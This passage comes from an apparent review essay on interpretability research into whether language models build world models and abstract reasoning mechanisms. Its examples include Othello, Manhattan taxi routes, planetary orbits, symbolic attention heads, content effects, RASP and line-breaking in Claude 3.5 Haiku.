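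*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer trained only on such lists, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. After 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a new model trained without any games that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possibilities, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

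The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board, the researchers edited its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model can't have learned what to do there from examples.

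Mitchell was unconvinced at first because, as *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from activations that held only a compressed copy of the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the current player's point of view, instead of "black", "white" and "empty". Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Linear probes did worse with the colour labels because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two in the way required.

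This also made editing the board much easier. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a "mine" or "yours" vector for a square, and the model's predictions matched the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

A person would fill in this board by updating it after each move. A transformer that did this would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and this one has eight. In 2024, a group of students in a training programme with Nanda investigated what the model does instead. Mitchell reports that they found "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board". For example, one neuron implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.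 It also applies only to those squares, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another rule.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represented the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, the model may be able to find the legal moves without knowing every disc. But editing its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so any shortcuts supplement that board rather than replace it.

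Mitchell accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient. Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. A person who understands Othello could play on a 10-by-10 board straight away, whereas rules about particular squares would not transfer.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

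Choosing legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping track of the board.

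They therefore propose two measures that test more than the next move. Suppose each column holds three discs and only the number of discs in each column matters. The moves "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same position, so a model that tracks the position should allow the same continuations after both. *Compression* measures how often it does. The moves "1, 2" and "1, 1" lead to different positions, but every column is still open in both, so the same next moves are legal. The difference shows up only in longer continuations, since two more discs in column 1 would fit after "1, 2" but not after "1, 1". *Distinction* measures whether the model's predictions reflect such differences.

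Vafa and colleagues trained transformers with 89 million to 1.5 billion parameters on taxi routes through Manhattan, then applied these measures to them. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" or "SW", and the models never saw a map. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and some from random walks. All of them chose a legal next turn almost every time, but they did much worse on compression. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

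The models also performed poorly when forced to take detours. The one trained on shortest routes normally produced a valid route 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the rate fell to 66%. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside these models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's current position. The last column of the table shows how many intersections they could identify with at least 90% accuracy. The other scores are from Vafa and colleagues.

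| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction recall (1 is perfect) | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 13% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The random-walk model also used its map. When the taxi was one turn away from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the taxi's position with that of another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The model chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, but in only 8% when they used random intersections instead. The model also represented streets. Given an intersection's representation and a direction, a linear probe identified the next intersection 89% of the time. A separate representation, which the researchers call a goal compass,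 pointed towards the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

The model produced such strange routes because it packs more than 4,000 intersections into a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. If a ride has lasted a long time and the destination is still far away, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the current position weakens. Another intersection can then become more active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

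Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 route pairs from the compression test. The model had represented the correct shared intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 on which it failed the test.

The random-walk model's failures were real, but they were poor evidence that its map was incoherent. But the repair was only partial, and the original verdict looks right for the models trained on shortest routes, which had no reliable representation of most intersections. Architecture also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on this task from adding layers and almost none from widening the residual stream. This makes sense if tracking a position takes many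 sequential steps.

### Planetary orbits

A map of Manhattan describes places, while a law of physics explains why things move as they do. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained them with a force that also applies to many other problems:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

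Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it a little training on a new task to see how it would generalise, a method they call an inductive bias probe. To apply this probe to the Connect-4 example, one could label each position "yes" or "no" at random and teach the model some of the labels. If the model generalises by position, a label learned after "1, 2" should carry over to "2, 1" but need not carry over to "1, 1".

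For the orbits, the new task was to predict the force on a planet, and the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces as examples. The model did badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in many solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. For each of five samples, they found a different, nonsensical formula. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

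The result was similar for Othello. A transformer that had learned to predict moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for different games that led to the same board. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which editing a network's internal board changed the moves it predicted, because a network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something else. But it does mean that the network's board is less useful than a person's would be.

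*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. Its internal map of positions was too imprecise to give the accurate distances that Newton's law requires.

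Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates. When a network's context included the last 100 positions, linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less accurately. When the context included only two positions, the probes instead recovered the force almost perfectly. The Keplerian networks, those with the longer context, also made more accurate long-range predictions, so training for prediction did not push them toward Newton's approach.

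The lack of a Newtonian force therefore doesn't show that a network has only a collection of special cases. An ellipse describes an orbit compactly, even though it doesn't explain it. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't test whether the networks used these quantities. The Newtonian result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a network that predicts the third position from the first two has to work out how the velocity changes, and that change is nearly proportional to the force.

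### Could rules of thumb be all there is?

A world model might consist of heuristics, although Mitchell contrasts world models with bags of heuristics. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, defines a heuristic as a simple, local function that a network learns from its training data, and proposes that "a bag of heuristics is all there is". On this view, a network generalises by combining its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The Othello findings would then show how a network builds a world model, and would not be evidence that it lacks one.

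This reply is right that simple parts don't rule out a general ability. A pocket calculator consists of logic gates that each follow a trivial local rule, but it can add numbers that nobody has added before. But as the essay concedes, almost any computation can be broken down into simple functions if their number is unlimited. Without a limit, the hypothesis is close to the any-mechanism version of the claim.

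How the rules are connected matters more than whether they are rules. In the Othello network, many rules contribute to one internal board, and changing a disc on that board changes the predictions for moves that depend on the disc, as one would expect from a world model. If each rule led straight from a pattern of moves to a prediction, there would be no common board to edit. But the network also has separate rules for similar patterns in different places, as one would expect from the heuristics account and from the bag of heuristics for arithmetic. Li and colleagues explicitly allow for such mixtures and give the Othello network as an example.

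### World models in general language models

Each transformer in these studies was trained only on sequences from one small world with fixed rules, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. A chatbot's training text describes countless situations, and keeping track of any one of them helps with only a tiny share of its predictions. Li and colleagues suspect that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is local world models, which operate only on certain kinds of input.

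*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models build rich internal world models. It cites, among other evidence, Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Llama-2, an open model from Meta, represents geographical locations and historical dates in a way that linear probes can read. Li and colleagues are more cautious about this finding because simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so the model may not have had to learn much to produce one. The finding would then be weak evidence against the word-statistics version of the claim.

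The experiments on Claude models described earlier are better evidence because they involved interventions. Swapping France for China met the requirement that a world model should affect the output. Similar swaps failed for other subjects, which fits the idea that world models are local.

Keeping track of a changing situation is harder than recalling facts about a country. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested this in eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Different sets of clues can leave the same seating arrangements possible, and a model that tracks those arrangements should accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21. These models are now very old, and the study examined only their answers. The taxi model showed that a system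 can represent the situation correctly and still score low because it doesn't use that representation reliably.

General language models can build a representation from information in the prompt and still fail to use it, according to a study by Lepori and colleagues that Beckmann and colleagues cite. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem with a task in which a model must infer from observations how a set of places is connected, then use that layout for a different purpose. According to its title, a few worked examples can prompt models to use a representation they have built. A model that fails this kind of test may therefore have the right representation and lack only a cue to use it.

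Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. The newer results strengthen the case for local maps, but they don't show that these models contain the kind of simulator at the top of Andreas's scale. To test for one in a general language model, researchers would have to change a cause in its representation of a situation, such as the mass of the Sun, and see whether the model correctly predicted consequences of the change that its training text had never described.

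## Are the mechanisms abstract or tied to particular content, and is human reasoning different?

The Othello network has separate rules for the same pattern of discs in different parts of the board, whereas a person who knows the game can apply one rule anywhere. Psychologists and philosophers discuss this difference as role-filler independence. In "the painting is north of Ali", the painting and Ali fill the two roles of the relation "north of". A mechanism is abstract if it gives the same result whatever fills the roles, and tied to content otherwise.

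To test whether a mechanism is abstract, researchers replace a filler, such as changing the painting to a mountain, and check that the result stays the same. They also replace the relation, such as changing "north of" to "south of", and check that the result changes. Replacing a filler is a fair test only if it doesn't change the right answer. For example, replacing a glass with a cushion in a story about a fall should change the prediction, because cushions don't break.

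### One mechanism for several languages

Translation is a convenient way to test whether a mechanism is abstract, because it changes every word of a problem but keeps the answer's meaning the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. All three graphs had the same main parts: features for the operation (finding an opposite), features for the word it applies to (small), and features that detect the language.

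The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal to make the model give a synonym, but that threshold was similar in all three languages.

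The sharing was incomplete. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. English also had a special status, because the shared features for "large" were connected more strongly to the English word than to its translations. In a broader test on translated paragraphs, the first and last layers used mostly language-specific features, while the middle layers shared many more features across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

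*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar experiment with the J-lens, the tool for reading words that a model is disposed to say. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长, the Chinese for "long". An English concept therefore helped cause the Chinese answer.

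These results are hard to reconcile with the word-statistics version of the claim, since the prompts have no words in common. They are weaker evidence of role-filler independence, because the Lindsey experiment tried only two adjectives. The J-lens swaps described earlier tested role-filler independence more directly, and they usually worked for countries but never for numbers. However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the failures were concentrated where the J-lens had barely detected the original concept, so the failures may reflect the limits of the lens rather than a mechanism tied to content.

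### Attention heads that handle symbols

The most direct evidence for an abstract mechanism comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of randomly chosen words that followed one of two rules. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt had two complete examples and one to finish, such as

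lamp, river, lamp

cloud, sock, cloud

ink, horn, ...

The answer is "ink", and the model got 95% of such problems right. Since the words are arbitrary, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. An ordinary induction head, which copies what followed the last occurrence of a word, doesn't help either, because "horn" has not occurred before.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head that solve the problem in sequence. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each complete example with the words before it. The second "lamp" matches the first word, so the heads attend to the first word and retrieve mostly its position, with little information about lamps. The residual stream at the second "lamp" then records that this word plays the role A, and the same happens at the second "cloud".

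At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend to the third word of each complete example, find the role A both times, and predict that A comes next. Finally, retrieval heads copy the word that plays the role A in the unfinished example, which gives "ink". Programmers call this last operation dereferencing, which means using a variable's name to fetch the value stored under it.

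Yang and colleagues tested whether the first two kinds of head carry roles rather than words by comparing examples such as "lamp, river, lamp" and "river, lamp, lamp". Both end in "lamp", which plays role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied the heads' outputs from an ABB prompt into the model's run on an ABA prompt. In the example above, this would shift the prediction from "ink" towards "horn", and they measured shifts of this kind.

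When they also removed a small share of any of the three kinds of heads, the probability of the right answer fell close to zero. Removing unimportant heads from the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left. The symbolic induction heads overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (the correlation between the two scores was 0.13), but they were largely the same as the function-vector heads (a correlation of 0.82), which carry a signal of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate.

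These heads perform the same operation on any words, and the model fails without them, so the heuristics version of the claim looks wrong for this task. But the task is very simple, and the researchers used only 20 prompts to find the heads and another 20 to test removing them. The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained traces of the particular words, so Yang and colleagues call the mechanism approximate and suggest that these traces might explain why content sometimes affects a model's reasoning.

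### What makes a mechanism abstract

Training can produce either an abstract mechanism or one tied to particular content for the same task. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules, with one complete example in each prompt. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations at the third word under the two rules. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new prompts and counted how often it switched to the answer that the other rule would give. A high rate means the model represents a word's role in the rule the same way whatever the word is.

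The rate depended on how varied the training data were. It was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for the 100-word vocabulary to 95%. The models with the small vocabulary had also learned to solve new prompts, so their accuracy did not show that they were solving them differently.

In another experiment, some words appeared in only one role during training. When every word did, models still solved new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but the switching rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. When the roles were then reversed, so that words that had always been A were now B, models trained with 100 words failed, while those with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

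The transformer architecture was not essential. A plain network without attention heads reached a switching rate of 100%, though it trained more slowly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a related result about the training goal. An older type of network trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. In a later study with the same data but a more realistic training goal, the models learned a rule based on sentence structure.

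Li and Webb's models developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3-70B did, but applied the rule to the new words in a different way. Even so, the results suggest that a large model's extremely varied training text favours abstract mechanisms. But unlike Yang and colleagues' random words, the words in ordinary text are not interchangeable. Stew is usually on a stove, and few texts describe a painting as being north of someone. Everyday situations therefore leave more room for shortcuts tied to particular things.

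Language models seem to use both abstract and content-specific mechanisms for formal logic. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied syllogisms such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". They found a circuit that suppresses the shared term B, which should not appear in the conclusion, whatever the argument is about. But other attention heads that carry commonsense knowledge partly contaminated the result.

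Psychologists have known for decades that content affects how people reason. People tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable and reject a valid one if its conclusion is not. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported a similar bias in the language models of the time. Content made little difference to people or models on easy inferences, but a substantial difference to both on harder problems. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) described the mechanisms behind these effects in models as poorly understood.

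### Coffee, soup and stew

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for content effects in everyday reasoning, then for their causes inside language models. They gave 142 people and 46 models short problems with two possible answers, in eleven categories that included directions, movement and changes of state. People answered 71% correctly (guessing would give 50%). Gemma-4-12b, the open Google model whose pattern of answers best matched people's, answered 61% correctly. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across the categories and the two ways of asking.

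In one set of problems, only one noun changed. Something is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the thing gets warmer or colder. It should get colder, since it isn't on the stove. People gave this answer 79% of the time for coffee and less than 1% of the time for stew.

How the question was asked also mattered. When the soup was on the table, only 31% said it would get colder. But when people learned that Ali had turned on the stove and the soup had got colder, and were asked where the soup was, 95% chose the table. They evidently knew how stoves work but didn't always use that knowledge.

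Carelessness does not explain this. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and, later in the session, repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to repeat their errors and could give reasons for them. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite a study in which people who could correctly state the rule for even numbers still sometimes judged 798 to be odd, and many who got it right said that it was "less even" than 400.

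Some of these answers may be more sensible than they look. A reader told that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove might reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The reader would be using a model of what people do in kitchens, and that model should treat stew and coffee differently. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. But this defense doesn't work for the compass problems, because turning around wouldn't plausibly move a painting from north to south.

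### Sorting the heads and removing them

To find what causes these effects in the models, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six variants of each problem, for a total of 2,730 pairs of an original and a variant. Three variants changed the content but kept the right answer, for example by replacing the painting with a vase. The other three changed the relation and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "north of" with "south of".

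They then scored every attention head by patching, which means copying a head's output from the model's run on a variant into its run on the original. The margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, and

effect of a head = margin on the original − margin after patching.

A head is content-sensitive if its average effect is much larger for the content variants than for the relation variants, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true. Gemma-4-12b had both kinds, and the content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

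Activations in the content-sensitive heads predicted which problems people would get wrong better than activations in the abstraction-sensitive heads did. The researchers also removed increasing numbers of each kind of head and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's. The match weakened quickly as content-sensitive heads were removed, but removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing heads at random did. On average, the correlation with people's answers was about 0.20 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without the abstraction-sensitive ones, and across 15 models the difference was about 0.14.

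Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models respond like people because they match patterns. The experiment is good evidence that content-sensitive heads cause the human-like pattern of errors. It is much weaker evidence about how the models reach correct answers, because a correlation measures only how answers vary from one problem to another.

Suppose that an abstract mechanism adds 2 to the margin for every problem, and that content-sensitive heads add 1 for coffee and subtract 3 for stew. The margins are then 3 and −1, so the model gets coffee right and stew wrong, as most people do. Removing the abstract mechanism lowers the margins to 1 and −3. The difference between coffee and stew is unchanged, so the model matches people just as well. Removing the content-sensitive heads instead makes both margins 2, so the model gets both problems right and no longer resembles people. In this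 example, the abstract mechanism contributes substantially to both margins, but the correlation with people's performance doesn't measure that contribution.

Accuracy is a better measure of that work, but the results are mixed. Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the average margin less than removing random heads did in gemma-4-12b, but more across the 15 models together. In both cases, removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than removing content-sensitive ones. This supports Studdiford and Lupyan, because a model that relied on abstraction-sensitive heads for its correct answers should have done much worse without them.

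But that result depends on whether the method found the right heads. To make the analysis practical for many models, the researchers estimated each head's effect from its direct contribution to the final scores. They report that these estimates agreed well with the effects of removing single heads. But the estimates leave out a head's contribution through later heads, which is how the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B contribute. The random heads were also not matched by layer. Removing heads from early layers can disrupt everything after them, so some of the damage from removing content-sensitive heads may be due to their position.

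### More accurate models resemble people less

The most accurate models in the study were less like people because they avoided many of the errors that people make. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, scored 0.90 for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for people.

Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect how these models reached their answers. They suggest that the models' representations may be no more abstract, and that further training may have taught the models to approach such tasks in a more suitable way. That is possible, but an abstract mechanism that overrides the influence of content would produce the same scores. The evidence about attention heads comes only from models that make many human-like errors, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

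DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that it shared some difficulties with people. It tended to write more on problems that people more often got wrong, even among problems in the same category.

### Do people reason differently?

Studdiford and Lupyan reject an argument common among sceptics, that a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details proves it matches patterns and doesn't reason. By that standard, people who expect stew to get warmer on a table aren't reasoning either. The two researchers find that conclusion dubious and argue that pattern matching suits everyday life, where details that seem irrelevant often matter.

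They removed heads from the models, but their evidence about the 142 human participants comes only from behaviour. Two systems can make the same errors for different reasons, and a model trained on text that people wrote could pick up human habits of judgement without the processes that produce them in people.

The same problem arises in linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a thought experiment by Resnik, who commented on their work, in which aliens learn to produce human language by reading everything people have written, and scientists can examine the aliens' brains. Resnik sees no reason to expect the aliens' mechanisms to correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald think that systems that solve the same problem often arrive at similar representations, but they agree that researchers have to show this case by case.

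Studdiford and Lupyan found heads that respond to the abstract structure of a problem, and they point out that a person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and see the mistake. They don't claim that people or language models lack abstract models of the world. So knowing that a system uses pattern matching doesn't tell us whether it is a person or a language model, or whether it can also reason abstractly. Someone who thinks that language models lack an ability people have needs to name it. Noticing and correcting one's own mistakes is a plausible candidate, and researchers could test for it by asking people and models to reconsider the problems they got wrong.

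## Do the mechanisms resemble ordinary software, or something unfamiliar?

People who call a language model a scaled pattern-matcher often add that it contains nothing new, only the logic of other digital systems at a far larger scale. One way to test this is to ask whether a programmer would recognise the mechanisms researchers have found. Some would look familiar, while others work more like a slide rule or a group of brain cells. Those others are "alien" in the sense of being unlike software, which is different from being unlike human thought or impossible to understand.

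### Transformer computations as short programs

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language with only the kinds of operation a transformer can carry out. Some operations work on each position of the text separately, as an MLP layer does. Others do the job of an attention head. For each position, *select* chooses which positions to read from, and *aggregate* averages the values there.

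One of their programs reverses a word. In plain notation, it is

length = 1 ÷ (average over all positions of a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere)

source = length − position − 1

output = the letter at the source position.

The letters of "hey" have positions 0, 1 and 2. The marker's average is 1/3, so the length is 3. The program gets the length from an average because attention can't count directly. The sources are then 2, 1 and 0, so the three positions copy "y", "e" and "h" in that order. A transformer can do this with one attention head to find the length, an MLP layer to do the subtraction, and an attention head in the next layer to copy the letters. The same steps would reverse "qzx", because none of them depends on which letters the word contains.

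Researchers can also turn such programs into working networks. *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) does the same for programs written in a language modelled on production systems, the sets of if-then rules that cognitive scientists use to describe thinking.

Writing a program that a transformer could run doesn't show that training would produce it. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to count, for each letter in a string, how many different letters occur equally often. It was right 99.9% of the time and its attention closely resembled that of their program, but they had trained it to copy the program's attention as well as its answers. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that for reversing a string, the trained network's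 attention matched the program's only partially. *Counting in Small Transformers* found that small transformers can learn either of two strategies for counting the items in a list, depending partly on the size of their vectors and MLP layers.

RASP also lets each position read from later ones, which the models behind chatbots can't do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) therefore uses a version called RASP-L, in which information flows only forwards. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody could write one in any programming language. The resemblance to software is therefore limited to small parts.

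### Pointers

In ordinary software, a pointer stores the address where a program can find a value. Language models seem to use something similar to keep track of who did what. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and a model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies how Llama-3-70B answers questions like this.

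As the model reads the story, it labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. The residual stream at "coffee" then holds the label "second drink", along with the labels "second character" and "second container", which together serve as an address. At the end of the question, the model assembles the same pair of labels from "Carla" and "cup". Attention matches the pair with the address at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". The model then uses that label as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback.

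To test this, they wrote a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and with new drinks. The correct answer to its question was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the residual stream at the final token of this story into the model's run on the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the stream held the word. But between layers 34 and 52, the copy made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither question. At those layers, the stream must have held something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word. The results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

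A lookback differs from an induction head because the model puts copies of the same label in two places, so that the later position can find the earlier one. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce this because the model processes the story before the question, so it helps to store each fact under an address that many questions could use. The label "second drink" works for any drink, which makes the mechanism hard to reconcile with the lookup version of the claim. But most of the evidence comes from stories with the same structure, and only from those the model handled correctly. The match between pointer and address is also approximate. The two copies only have to score highly when an attention head compares them, whereas in a conventional program an address that is off by one points to the wrong place.

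Nanda's comparison of shared concept directions to interfaces in good code also supports the resemblance to software. In the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda says it doesn't matter which direction the parts of a model use for a concept as long as they all use the same one, and suggests that training gradually settles which one that is. Nanda expects exceptions where only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit uses it, because those two may use a direction that no other part uses. So we should expect a model to be modular where many parts share a concept, but perhaps not elsewhere.

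### What a single pass can compute

An ordinary program can repeat a step as many times as a problem requires, but a transformer can't do this in a single pass because it has a fixed number of layers. RASP has no loops of variable length for the same reason.

Theorists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with a class of parallel circuits called TC⁰. A TC⁰ circuit is a network of gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, though no faster than some polynomial, such as its square or cube, and the number of layers must stay fixed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) states the main result, that for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, some TC⁰ circuit computes almost exactly the same outputs. On an input of length n, the error is at most 2^(−p(n)), where p can be any polynomial.

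Suppose a prompt lists the flights between many airports and asks whether a traveller can get from one airport to another. The journey might take hundreds of flights, and theorists believe no TC⁰ circuit can solve this problem for lists of every length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer could solve it if the number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input's length. This might be enough because a network that has found every pair of airports within two flights of each other can combine these pairs to find those within four, then eight, so ten rounds cover journeys of about 1,000 flights. Widening the layers instead would be impractical, because the necessary width would grow faster than any polynomial.

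The result assumes that the transformer has limited numerical precision and answers without writing out intermediate steps. The conclusion that it can't solve the flight problem also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than certain other classes, which theorists widely believe. The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a model with a hundred layers might still solve every flight problem that anyone would put in a prompt.

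Transformers can exceed this limit by writing out enough reasoning steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains how a transformer can use the tokens it writes to record the state and memory of a simulated computer, then carry out the computation one step at a time. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer remains within TC⁰.

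*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) links the limit on a single pass to models' poor performance on tasks that need many steps. But these theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights. A single pass has much in common with the fixed circuits in a computer chip, though it is unlike a program with a loop. The limit also applies whether a model uses rules of thumb or exact algorithms, so it isn't evidence for either.

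### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

To keep lines within a fixed width, a programmer would write a rule such as "start a new line if the characters so far plus the next word exceed the width". But a language model receives tokens, which don't come with a character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

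One of the prompts has lines that wrap at 50 characters. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, this would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, and the model writes it on the same line.

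The model begins by estimating how many characters are in the line so far, mostly using attention heads in its first two layers. Each of the main heads roughly counts the tokens since the last line break, multiplies by the average token length of about four characters, and adjusts the result if the tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads cover different stretches of the line, and the model adds up their outputs.

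The model stores the count as a position on a curve. The researchers averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisted curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions. A separate dimension for every count would waste space, while a single dimension would either need enormous numbers for the high counts or put neighbouring counts too close together. The model also computes the width of earlier lines and stores it on a similar curve, at the tokens for line breaks.

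To compare the count with the width, an attention head rotates one curve against the other. A simplified version uses a dial with 2 degrees for each character. The count of 42 is at 84 degrees and the width of 50 is at 100. Suppose that the head turns every count forward by 16 degrees, or 8 characters, and then measures the match:

match = cos(count angle + 16° − width angle).

At 42 characters, the angles coincide and the match is 1. At 12 characters, they are 60 degrees apart and the match is 0.5. So the head responds most strongly when about 8 characters are left. The same rotation works for any width; at a width of 80, the match peaks at 72 characters. If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep rising instead of peaking near the end of the line.

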